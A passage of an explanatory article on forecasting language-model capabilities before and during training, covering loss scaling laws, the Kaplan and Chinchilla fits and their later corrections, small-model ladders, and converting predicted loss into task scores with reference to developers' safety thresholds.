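# Forecasting what an AI model will be able to do, before and during its training

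## What a capability forecast is and what it needs

A capability forecast is an estimate, made before or during an AI model's training, of what the model will be able to do once training is complete. Developers need forecasts mostly because training is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that computing for a leading training run costs about $500 million and expects the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. At those prices a developer gets one attempt, so engineers first train much smaller models with the same recipe, fit a curve to their results, and extend the curve to the size they intend to build.

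The same method can help developers forecast, before a large training run, whether the finished model will cross a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. If a forecaster wrongly predicts that a model will stay below the threshold, the company may be left holding a dangerous model with security that wasn't designed for it. Wrongly predicting that the model will cross the threshold wastes money and causes delay. Developers can't always wait until release to find out, because some safeguards apply earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness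 Framework* requires them during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level, whatever the company plans to do with the model.

### How developers train and measure a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Before training, software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the network receives stretches of this text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and it produces a base model that is good at continuing text.

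Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, such as answers to mathematics problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing during use, and less from size alone. This complicates forecasting because the best-established curves describe pre-training, while thresholds apply to the finished model.

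Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is about six operations per parameter per token. Computing the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶.

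Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.70 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in fifteen, and a loss of 1.95 means about one in seven.

Customers care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so developers also run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The result is a task score, such as the share of questions answered correctly. Developers can measure both loss and task scores during training because they regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints.

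### What a power law is

When engineers plot loss against training compute for a series of well-trained models, the points tend to follow a formula of this kind:

L = E + a / Cᵇ

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes. Human text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes give the right token a low probability. The rest, a / Cᵇ, is the reducible loss. It follows a power law, so multiplying compute by ten always shrinks it by the same factor, which depends on the exponent b. The numbers below are made up, with E = 1.70 and b = 0.15, and the logarithms are base ten.

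| Training compute | Reducible loss | Logarithm of reducible loss | Total loss | Logarithm of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.70 | 0.431 |
| 10²¹ | 0.71 | −0.15 | 2.41 | 0.382 |
| 10²² | 0.50 | −0.30 | 2.20 | 0.343 |
| 10²³ | 0.35 | −0.45 | 2.05 | 0.313 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.25 | −0.60 | 1.95 | 0.290 |

The logarithm of the reducible loss drops by exactly 0.15 in every row, so it plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Subtracting E from both sides of the formula and taking logarithms also gives a straight line, log(L − E) = log a − b log C, with slope −b. The logarithm of the total loss drops by about 0.05 at first and by only 0.02 at the end. Its curve bends because the fixed 1.70 makes up a growing share of the total loss.

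A forecaster who ignored the irreducible loss E and drew a straight line through the first two total losses would predict 1.71 at 10²⁴ operations, where the formula gives 1.95. E is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are still far above it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, made several independent fits to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data but diverged further from it, mainly because their estimates of E varied so much.

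### Where the curves came from

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese internet company Baidu gave the idea its first broad test in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on slices of the training data, each about double the last, and searched for the best model size at each step. Error fell as a power law in all four fields. The exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35, where most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1, and the team could not explain the difference. Better network designs lowered the error curve but did not make it steeper.

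Hestness and colleagues also described where the straight line stops. A model trained on very little data does no better than guessing, so there is no slope to measure. With enough data, the line should flatten at the irreducible error, although none of their real applications reached that point.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) applied the method to transformers, the network design behind most leading models today, with sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell as a power law in parameters (exponent 0.076), data (0.095) and compute (0.050), as long as neither of the other two quantities was a bottleneck. The improvement is slow. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by about 5%, so halving the loss through size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

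The basic formulas of Kaplan and colleagues have no irreducible term, though they note that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Their exponents therefore describe the total loss and aren't directly comparable with exponents for the reducible loss. In the made-up table, the total loss also falls at first with an exponent of about 0.05, while the reducible loss has an exponent of 0.15.

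The paper also advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Several of the largest models of the next two years followed this pattern and were trained on about 300 billion tokens each. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this at full size, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, with the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. The Chinchilla formula is still the usual starting point for fitting a loss curve, although *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted part of the same data and arrived at substantially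 different values for the formula's constants.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the large disagreement between these two careful groups mostly to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments during training. The earlier team used one schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Lourie and colleagues point to two further explanations in later work, how parameters were counted and poor tuning, both of which distort results for small models most. The earlier curves still looked excellent, which I think is the uncomfortable part for a forecaster.

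 Smooth fits over many orders of magnitude gave no warning that the advice drawn from them was wrong.

Developers have since deliberately moved away from Chinchilla's ratio of training data to model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists about 1.7 training tokens per parameter for GPT-3, 20 for Chinchilla and about 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3. A ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to use afterwards. A forecaster therefore needs to know how a planned run divides its compute between model size and data, because the total alone does not determine the loss.

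### Loss, task score and threshold

People use these curves to forecast a model's loss, its score on a particular task, and whether it will cross a threshold. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) was early to point out that these are not equally predictable, contrasting predictable loss with "unpredictable specific capabilities".

Loss is the easiest to forecast because it averages over an enormous number of small predictions, but this averaging also hides individual skills. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 1% to 99%. The model has gone from getting sums almost always wrong to getting them almost always right, but its overall loss has fallen by less than 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

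Forecasting a task score therefore requires a second curve that converts loss into score. This curve has its own error and can also magnify the error in the loss forecast. If a score climbs from 20% to 70% while the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.90, a loss forecast that is off by 0.02, or about 1%, makes the score forecast off by ten points. Many tasks have no dependable curve, and Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. They also write that models with equal loss have similar capabilities, including ones nobody could have named in advance, as long as their pre-training data is the same. This does not hold when the data differs.

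Chinchilla shows how uneven the conversion can be. It averaged 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects but worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average was also higher than people forecasting by judgement had expected. A panel of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

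Forecasting whether a model will reach a threshold takes another step, because the threshold describes a real-world effect, such as real help to a would-be attacker, and a benchmark is only a proxy for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets European and Californian rules, treats its automated tests this way. Some of them can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has reached a threshold, so a forecaster may have to predict scores without knowing which ones will count.

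The proxies can be wrong in either direction. A benchmark overstates ability if its questions were in the training data, or if real work is messier than the test. It understates ability if the testers did a poor job of elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out a model's best performance. For instance, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out.

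Scores can also change quickly between releases. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In these exercises, the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable systems. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach its "High" level for cybersecurity. That policy is sensible when the forecast is weak, but it doesn't distinguish between models.

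### The order of the work

A forecaster does best to start with the most dependable step, training a ladder (a series of small models of increasing size, all built with the same recipe) and fitting its loss curve. The forecaster then converts the predicted loss into a task score. If the planned model has a different architecture or comes from another model family, the forecaster must work out how much of the old curve still applies, and then ask whether any theory gives reason to expect the curve to continue beyond the data.

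Even a well-supported curve can miss a jump, which is a much steeper rise in a skill than the earlier points suggested. Tests on small models may give some warning, and a study of the network's internal structure may reveal the cause. Once the large run is under way, the forecaster can test checkpoints to replace predictions with measurements, and revise the date and safety margin for the threshold. The width of that margin should depend a good deal on how accurate earlier forecasts were.

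## Training small models and fitting the loss curve

The formula L = E + a / Cᵇ predicts loss from compute alone, so it works only for models that all divide their compute between size and data in the best way. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with two inputs instead:

L(N, D) = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is again the irreducible loss. A / Nᵅ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / Dᵝ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. This form is older than Chinchilla. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) trace it to a 2019 paper by Jonathan Rosenfeld's group and propose a longer formula for curves that change slope partway.

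A forecaster has to estimate five constants (E, A, B, α and β) from small models, accurately enough that the formula still holds for a model that takes thousands of times more compute.

### Building the ladder

The models in the ladder need to vary in size and in training data separately. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, N and D rise together, and the fit can't separate their effects on loss. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this by training each model size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. They also trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget, loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest are trained on too little text. The ladder should also include ratios of tokens to parameters close to the planned model's, or the forecaster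 will have to extrapolate in that ratio as well as in scale.

Engineers next tune the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts. They include the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of tokens the model processes between updates to its parameters. The best values change with scale, so using the same values for every model makes some of them perform worse than they could. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, searched for good values on models of 5 to 108 million parameters, fitted power laws to the results, and used those to choose values for models of up to 901 million parameters. The search took 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations, more than the 1.5 × 10²⁰ for a full set of ladder runs at a constant learning rate. They write that searching only on models of 57 million parameters or fewer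 would have given similar values with less than a tenth of the computation.

Engineers usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until the run ends. This decay has to match the length of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss got noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. A checkpoint from early in a long run is therefore a poor substitute for a short run, because its learning rate is still high, which keeps its loss high. Each token budget needs its own run, which roughly doubled the compute Porian and colleagues needed for their ladder.

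Software then searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared logarithms of the losses using the Huber loss, which penalises small errors in proportion to their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, so one failed run can't distort the whole curve. They set the boundary between small and large errors at 0.001. With a higher boundary, the fit followed the runs that used the least compute too closely and predicted larger runs badly. Such a search can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so they started it from a grid of 4,500 initial guesses and kept the best result.

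The forecaster should leave the largest models out of the fit and use them as a test, because a formula can closely match the runs it was fitted to and still predict larger runs poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows this with Hoffmann and colleagues' own data. The Chinchilla formula describes the data well when fitted to all of the runs, but when fitted only to the runs that used less compute, it predicts the others less accurately as the gap in compute grows.

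The last step is to estimate intervals for the fitted constants, usually with the bootstrap. This means drawing a new set of runs at random from the old one, allowing repeats, fitting the formula again, and repeating the process a few thousand times. The spread of the results indicates how much the constants depend on which runs happened to be in the set. It does not account for bad tuning or a wrong formula, because every redraw comes from the same badly tuned runs and every refit uses the same formula.

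### A worked example with two sets of constants

Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, 1 billion raised to the power 0.34 is about 1,148, so the size term is 406.4 / 1,148, or 0.354. Twenty billion raised to the power 0.28 is about 766, so the data term is 410.7 / 766, or 0.536. Adding the irreducible 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 2.58. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and took about 4,900 times as much compute as the smaller model. Its size and data terms are 0.083 and 0.163, which give a predicted loss of 1.94.

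Two years later Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered them from the colours of the points in a published chart, which gave each loss to within about 0.01. Their fit to 240 runs gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They also found more precise versions of the original constants in the source file of the Chinchilla paper: E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, with the same A and B. Putting all three sets into the formula gives these losses:

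| Parameters | Training tokens | Published constants, rounded | Published constants, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 2.11 | 2.13 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The original runs went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so only the top two rows lie within the range of the data. In those rows, the unrounded constants and the refit agree to within about 0.02. They differ by 0.05 at Chinchilla's scale and by 0.08 at a trillion parameters, and at larger scales the gap approaches 0.12, the difference between their irreducible losses. The published fit's prediction for the trillion-parameter model is 1.79. Under the refit, no model could reach that loss because it is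 below the irreducible loss, even though both fits used largely the same runs.

Rounding the constants also introduces error. The gap of 0.05 between the rounded constants and the refit in the top row comes entirely from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because β is the exponent on a token count in the billions, this small change inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. A forecaster who uses a published curve should get the constants to at least four decimal places.

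The remaining disagreement comes from a software mistake, which one of Chinchilla's lead authors has confirmed. The fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. This made the value it was minimizing so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. The same mistake produced very narrow confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows with compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. The Epoch AI team estimates that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the original team probably had fewer than 500.

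Even with the mistake corrected, the irreducible loss, E, remains uncertain. Its standard error in the refit is 0.03, and the estimate also depends on which runs are included. The Epoch AI team left out five runs that had very few tokens for their size and unusually high losses. Adding them back to the other 240 raised E from 1.82 to 1.89. This shift is more than two standard errors and about three quarters of the improvement in loss that the refit predicts between Chinchilla and the trillion-parameter model.

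The estimate of E shifts so easily because it can trade off against the data exponent, β. Over a limited range of scales, a low floor approached slowly produces much the same losses as a high floor approached quickly. Across the three fits, E rises from 1.69 to 1.82 to 1.89 as β rises from 0.28 to 0.37 to 0.45. The floor would be easier to estimate if theory could fix the exponents in advance, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) proposes a theoretical data exponent of one third. Until the exponents are settled, E is the main source of uncertainty in a long extrapolation because it makes up nearly all of the predicted loss. At a trillion parameters, the refit attributes only 0.06 of the loss to limited model size and data combined.

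### From size and data to compute

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute. Since C is about 6ND, choosing N fixes D at C / 6N. A larger model shrinks the size term, but it leaves compute for fewer tokens, so the data term grows. Making the model 1% larger cuts the size term by about α percent, and using 1% fewer tokens raises the data term by about β percent. The loss is lowest where the gain and the cost are equal:

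α × A / Nᵅ = β × B / Dᵝ

Because this has to hold at every budget, the two terms must shrink at the same rate as compute grows. Replacing D with C / 6N and solving for N shows that the best model size grows in proportion to C raised to the power β / (α + β), and the best number of tokens in proportion to C raised to the power α / (α + β). Putting either result back into its own term gives the same answer, so for models with the best division of compute:

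L − E is proportional to C raised to the power −αβ / (α + β)

This is the exponent b in the one-input formula. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it is 0.0952 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give 0.155 for the unrounded constants and 0.178 for the refit. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the reducible loss by about 30% under the published fit and 34% under the refit. The compute exponent is about half as large as α or β because the extra compute is split between a larger model and more text.

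The balance condition is also a useful check on a fit. At Chinchilla's scale, the unrounded published constants give 0.029 on the size side and 0.041 on the data side, which implies that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. The optimum under those constants is about 70 tokens per parameter. But Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, following two of their other methods, which estimate the best sizes more directly from the runs. The refit gives 0.028 on both sides and an optimum of about 20, so all three methods now agree, which is good evidence that the refit is better. The best ratio is still uncertain far outside the range of the data. For runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, *Chinchilla Scaling* puts it anywhere between 4 and 40.

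### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla divided compute differently

Kaplan and colleagues favour size over data, with the best model size growing as compute to the power 0.73, against about 0.5 for Hoffmann and colleagues. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's, known as the Chinchilla rule, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2 (2019) and by a factor of 4 for one on the scale of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM (2022).

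Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier team's learning-rate schedule, but they had not tested whether a different schedule would change the rule. Porian and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the earlier set-up, confirming that it gave the earlier answer, and then correcting one thing at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. In this table, the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the exponent shown. Each row keeps the corrections above it unless noted otherwise.

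| Set-up | Exponent on the two datasets |
|---|---|
| Earlier team's set-up | 0.84 and 0.86 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 and 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| Match the decay to each run's length | 0.57 and 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each size, with no decay | 0.50 and 0.52 |

(The top row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw result was 0.88. They brought it down to 0.73 with a correction for batch size.)

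Kaplan and colleagues did not count the compute used by a model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This matters little for a large model, but the layer accounts for roughly 90% of the total compute in the smallest ones, so the omission greatly understated how much they used. The warm-up had a fixed length of about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the whole ideal run for many small models, so those models needed extra text to get past it. The batch size was also fixed, at about half a million tokens, so small models with the best division of compute between model size and training text got only a few hundred weight updates. Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of the run made little difference, although Hoffmann and colleagues had given the mismatch as their explanation.

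Each of the three faults that mattered affected small models most, so together they changed the line's slope but left it straight. R² measures how closely points follow a line, with 1 being a perfect fit. It was 0.998 and 0.999 on the two datasets for the rebuilt faulty set-up, and 0.998 and 0.997 for the fully corrected one, so it could not have shown which set-up gave the wrong rule.

When Porian and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each compute budget, the standard formula could accurately extend only the curve from the fully tuned set-up. They then trained one more model, with 901 million parameters and 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. Learning-rate decay matters more for predicting loss than for deciding how to divide compute between model size and data. It lowers the loss by an amount that grows with scale, so small models trained without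 it can indicate the right model size but still give the wrong loss for a large run that uses decay.

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion almost entirely by calculation. When Kaplan and colleagues counted a model's size, they had left out embedding parameters, which convert each token into a list of numbers. Pearce and Song rewrote Chinchilla's formula to leave them out too, then simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. The simulated models gave an exponent of 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the refit, close to Kaplan's 0.73. The rewritten relationship is not a power law, but over that range a power law fits it closely. To check the result, they trained five real models of up to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

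Pearce and Song attribute most of the discrepancy to counting, while Porian and colleagues also attribute it to warm-up and tuning. They differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the corrected figure of 0.73, and Porian and colleagues the raw 0.88. Porian and colleagues' stepwise experiments are stronger evidence on the causes because they changed the suspected faults directly and used about a thousand times more compute than Pearce and Song's. The Chinchilla rule itself is no longer much in doubt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested Chinchilla's method under a range of deliberate disturbances and confirmed the rule.

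### How much tuning a small ladder needs

Small models are attractive because they take little compute to train. When data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so training one 1-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million parameters. Many researchers had given up on ladders this small because they found them too erratic. Lourie and colleagues investigated whether the models' size or their tuning was the cause. They fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on models of 67 and 134 million, and kept models of 268 million for a final test.

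The results depended most on how many configurations, or combinations of hyperparameters, they tried at each scale. With 4 per scale, they could see no scaling law. With 16, the points were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries a handful of settings at every scale will therefore get close to the best loss for the large models but miss it for the small ones, which tilts the curve in the same way as the earlier team's mistakes did.

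The other refinements made the law more accurate, though it was already visible without them. Choosing the best configuration separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error on the test models, and decaying the learning rate cut it by 98%. The way Lourie and colleagues counted parameters made little difference to how well they could predict loss, because a formula can absorb a different count into its constants. This need not conflict with the 2024 findings, which concerned how to divide compute.

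Lourie and colleagues also worked out how to spread a fixed budget over the ladder of model sizes. An error at either end tilts the line more than one in the middle, so the middle sizes need the least care. The smallest models can be run very many times because each run takes almost no compute. Lourie and colleagues have not yet tested the full plan.

Even a well-tuned ladder of small models can only predict so far ahead. The law held from 34 to 268 million parameters, an increase of about eightfold in size and 64-fold in compute. Over longer extrapolations, the spread between Lourie and colleagues' independent estimates of E, the irreducible loss, becomes the main source of error. When they compared two transformer designs, the predicted winner at very large scale depended on whether they assumed that both designs had the same irreducible loss. More runs at the same small sizes would narrow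 the spread only slowly, and training larger models would help more.

### How far a published curve can be trusted

A better formula may make it possible to forecast somewhat further beyond the small runs. In Chinchilla's formula, extra text helps small and large models equally, whereas in Kaplan and colleagues' formula the benefit depends on the model's size. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two approaches and compares the result with Chinchilla's formula on several sets of runs. On one full set, the new formula roughly halved the error between the fitted points but barely reduced it far beyond them, from 2.46 to 2.32. On a more restricted selection of the same runs, it cut the error far beyond the fitted points from 9.82 to 1.57. The choice of formula seems to matter most when the ladder covers few combinations of model size and data.

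Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a related problem in their own results. They divided their best runs into thirds by compute and fitted a straight line to each third. The lines gave different projections because the underlying trend bends slightly. They left the bend out of their formula and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for very large models.

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a fitted curve can safely be extrapolated. Most of the papers used models with less than 1 billion parameters, and only 13 went beyond 2 billion. The papers that reported the number of data points per fit used from 4 to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50.

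The survey also shows that outsiders can rarely check a curve. Of the 51 papers, 28 described how they fitted their curve and 19 shared their analysis code. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, a choice that is partly why Kaplan and Chinchilla reached different results. Only 17 provided the measured scores or the models' checkpoints, which anyone would need to refit the curve. The Chinchilla paper did not provide its losses in usable form either, and the mistake in its constants went uncorrected for two years, until the Epoch AI team read the losses off the chart.

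## Turning predicted loss into a predicted task score

A forecaster with a good loss curve can use a second curve to convert the predicted loss into a task score, or skip the loss and fit a curve directly from compute to the score. The direct fit avoids the second curve's error but relies on scores, which are noisier than losses.

### The usual curves

To convert loss into accuracy, forecasters often use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

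accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, and exp means the number e raised to the power in brackets. The score from pure guessing is b, the highest possible score is a + b, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the curve is there. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this sigmoid because a weak model has a high loss and scores no better than guessing, while a strong model has a low loss and approaches a perfect score. The sigmoid is hard to extrapolate if every small model scores no better than guessing, because the data then don't show where the score will start to rise.

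Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, use an exponential for the error rate, the share of answers that a model gets wrong:

error = ε − c × exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate at a very high loss, and c and γ set how fast the error rate falls as the loss falls. This curve has three constants instead of four, so fitting it takes fewer models. It doesn't level off near a perfect score, so it suits tasks on which models still score far below perfect.

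The usual direct curve is a power law in the logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed:

−log(pass rate) = A / Cᵅ

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives this form from the scaling law for loss, using model size in place of compute. A model writes an answer one token at a time, so its probability of writing the whole answer is the product of the probabilities it gives each token. If an answer has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, it will write the whole answer about 3% of the time. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into the sum of the tokens' losses. If those losses all fall as power laws with the same exponent, their sum also falls as a power law with that exponent.

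The derivation assumes that one correct answer is much likelier than any other, that all its tokens improve at the same rate, and that none of them has any irreducible loss. These assumptions are more plausible for an arithmetic problem than for an essay. This made-up example has an exponent of 0.22:

| Training compute | −log₁₀ of pass rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 5.00 | 0.001% |
| 10²⁰ | 3.00 | 0.1% |
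| 10²¹ | 1.80 | 1.6% |
| 10²² | 1.08 | 8.3% |
| 10²³ | 0.65 | 22% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.39 | 41% |

The middle column shrinks by 40% in every row. But a developer who gave each model one try at each of 100 problems would probably score the first two models at zero and have nothing to fit there.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts of GPT-4's loss and of its score on a task. To predict the loss, OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible term to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

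The task was HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. OpenAI fitted the direct power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, using models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in many tries. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one in the published chart, was very accurate. The forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

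This was a real forecast over a thousandfold gap in compute, so it is unusually strong evidence. It is weaker evidence about dangerous skills, because the method excludes tasks that small models can't do, and those matter most to a forecaster worried about a threshold. OpenAI also didn't disclose GPT-4's size, data or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the fit.

The average logarithm of the pass rates also differs from the score people usually quote, which is the average pass rate. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%, the same as for a model that solves both problems 30% of the time. To predict the average pass rate from the average logarithm, a forecaster also has to know how pass rates vary between problems.

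OpenAI gives one example of a skill that remained hard to predict, a task called hindsight neglect from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the model first sees examples in which every bet with a positive expected value won and every bet with a negative one lost, and then has to judge a bet whose outcome went the other way, such as a good bet that happened to lose. The right answer depends on the expected value, but judging by the outcome would also give the right answer in every example. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster who extended the earlier curve would have predicted the wrong direction.

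### Averages and single tasks

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. For each collection, they fitted the exponential to six of the smaller models and predicted the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with about 20 times as much compute as those six combined. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error rate. ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA are sets of science questions. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it has to choose the continuation of a story that makes sense.

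| Training data | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 17% | 15% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 8% | 14% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 2% | 17% | 82% | 2.9% |

The average was far easier to predict than any single task, presumably because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But the forecast of the average depended heavily on the largest of the six models. When Gadre and colleagues removed it from the fit, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. The six models also took about 11 times as much compute as the models needed to predict loss. Thresholds concern a single skill, so an average is of little use for them.

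Bhagia and colleagues tried to forecast accuracy on individual tasks using a "ladder" of 16 small models. The ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained for four different lengths. Training it took less than 1% of the compute used for the two models they wanted to predict, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens, respectively. They used a task loss instead of loss on general text. Task loss is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They predicted this loss with the Chinchilla formula, then converted it into accuracy with a sigmoid fitted to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder.

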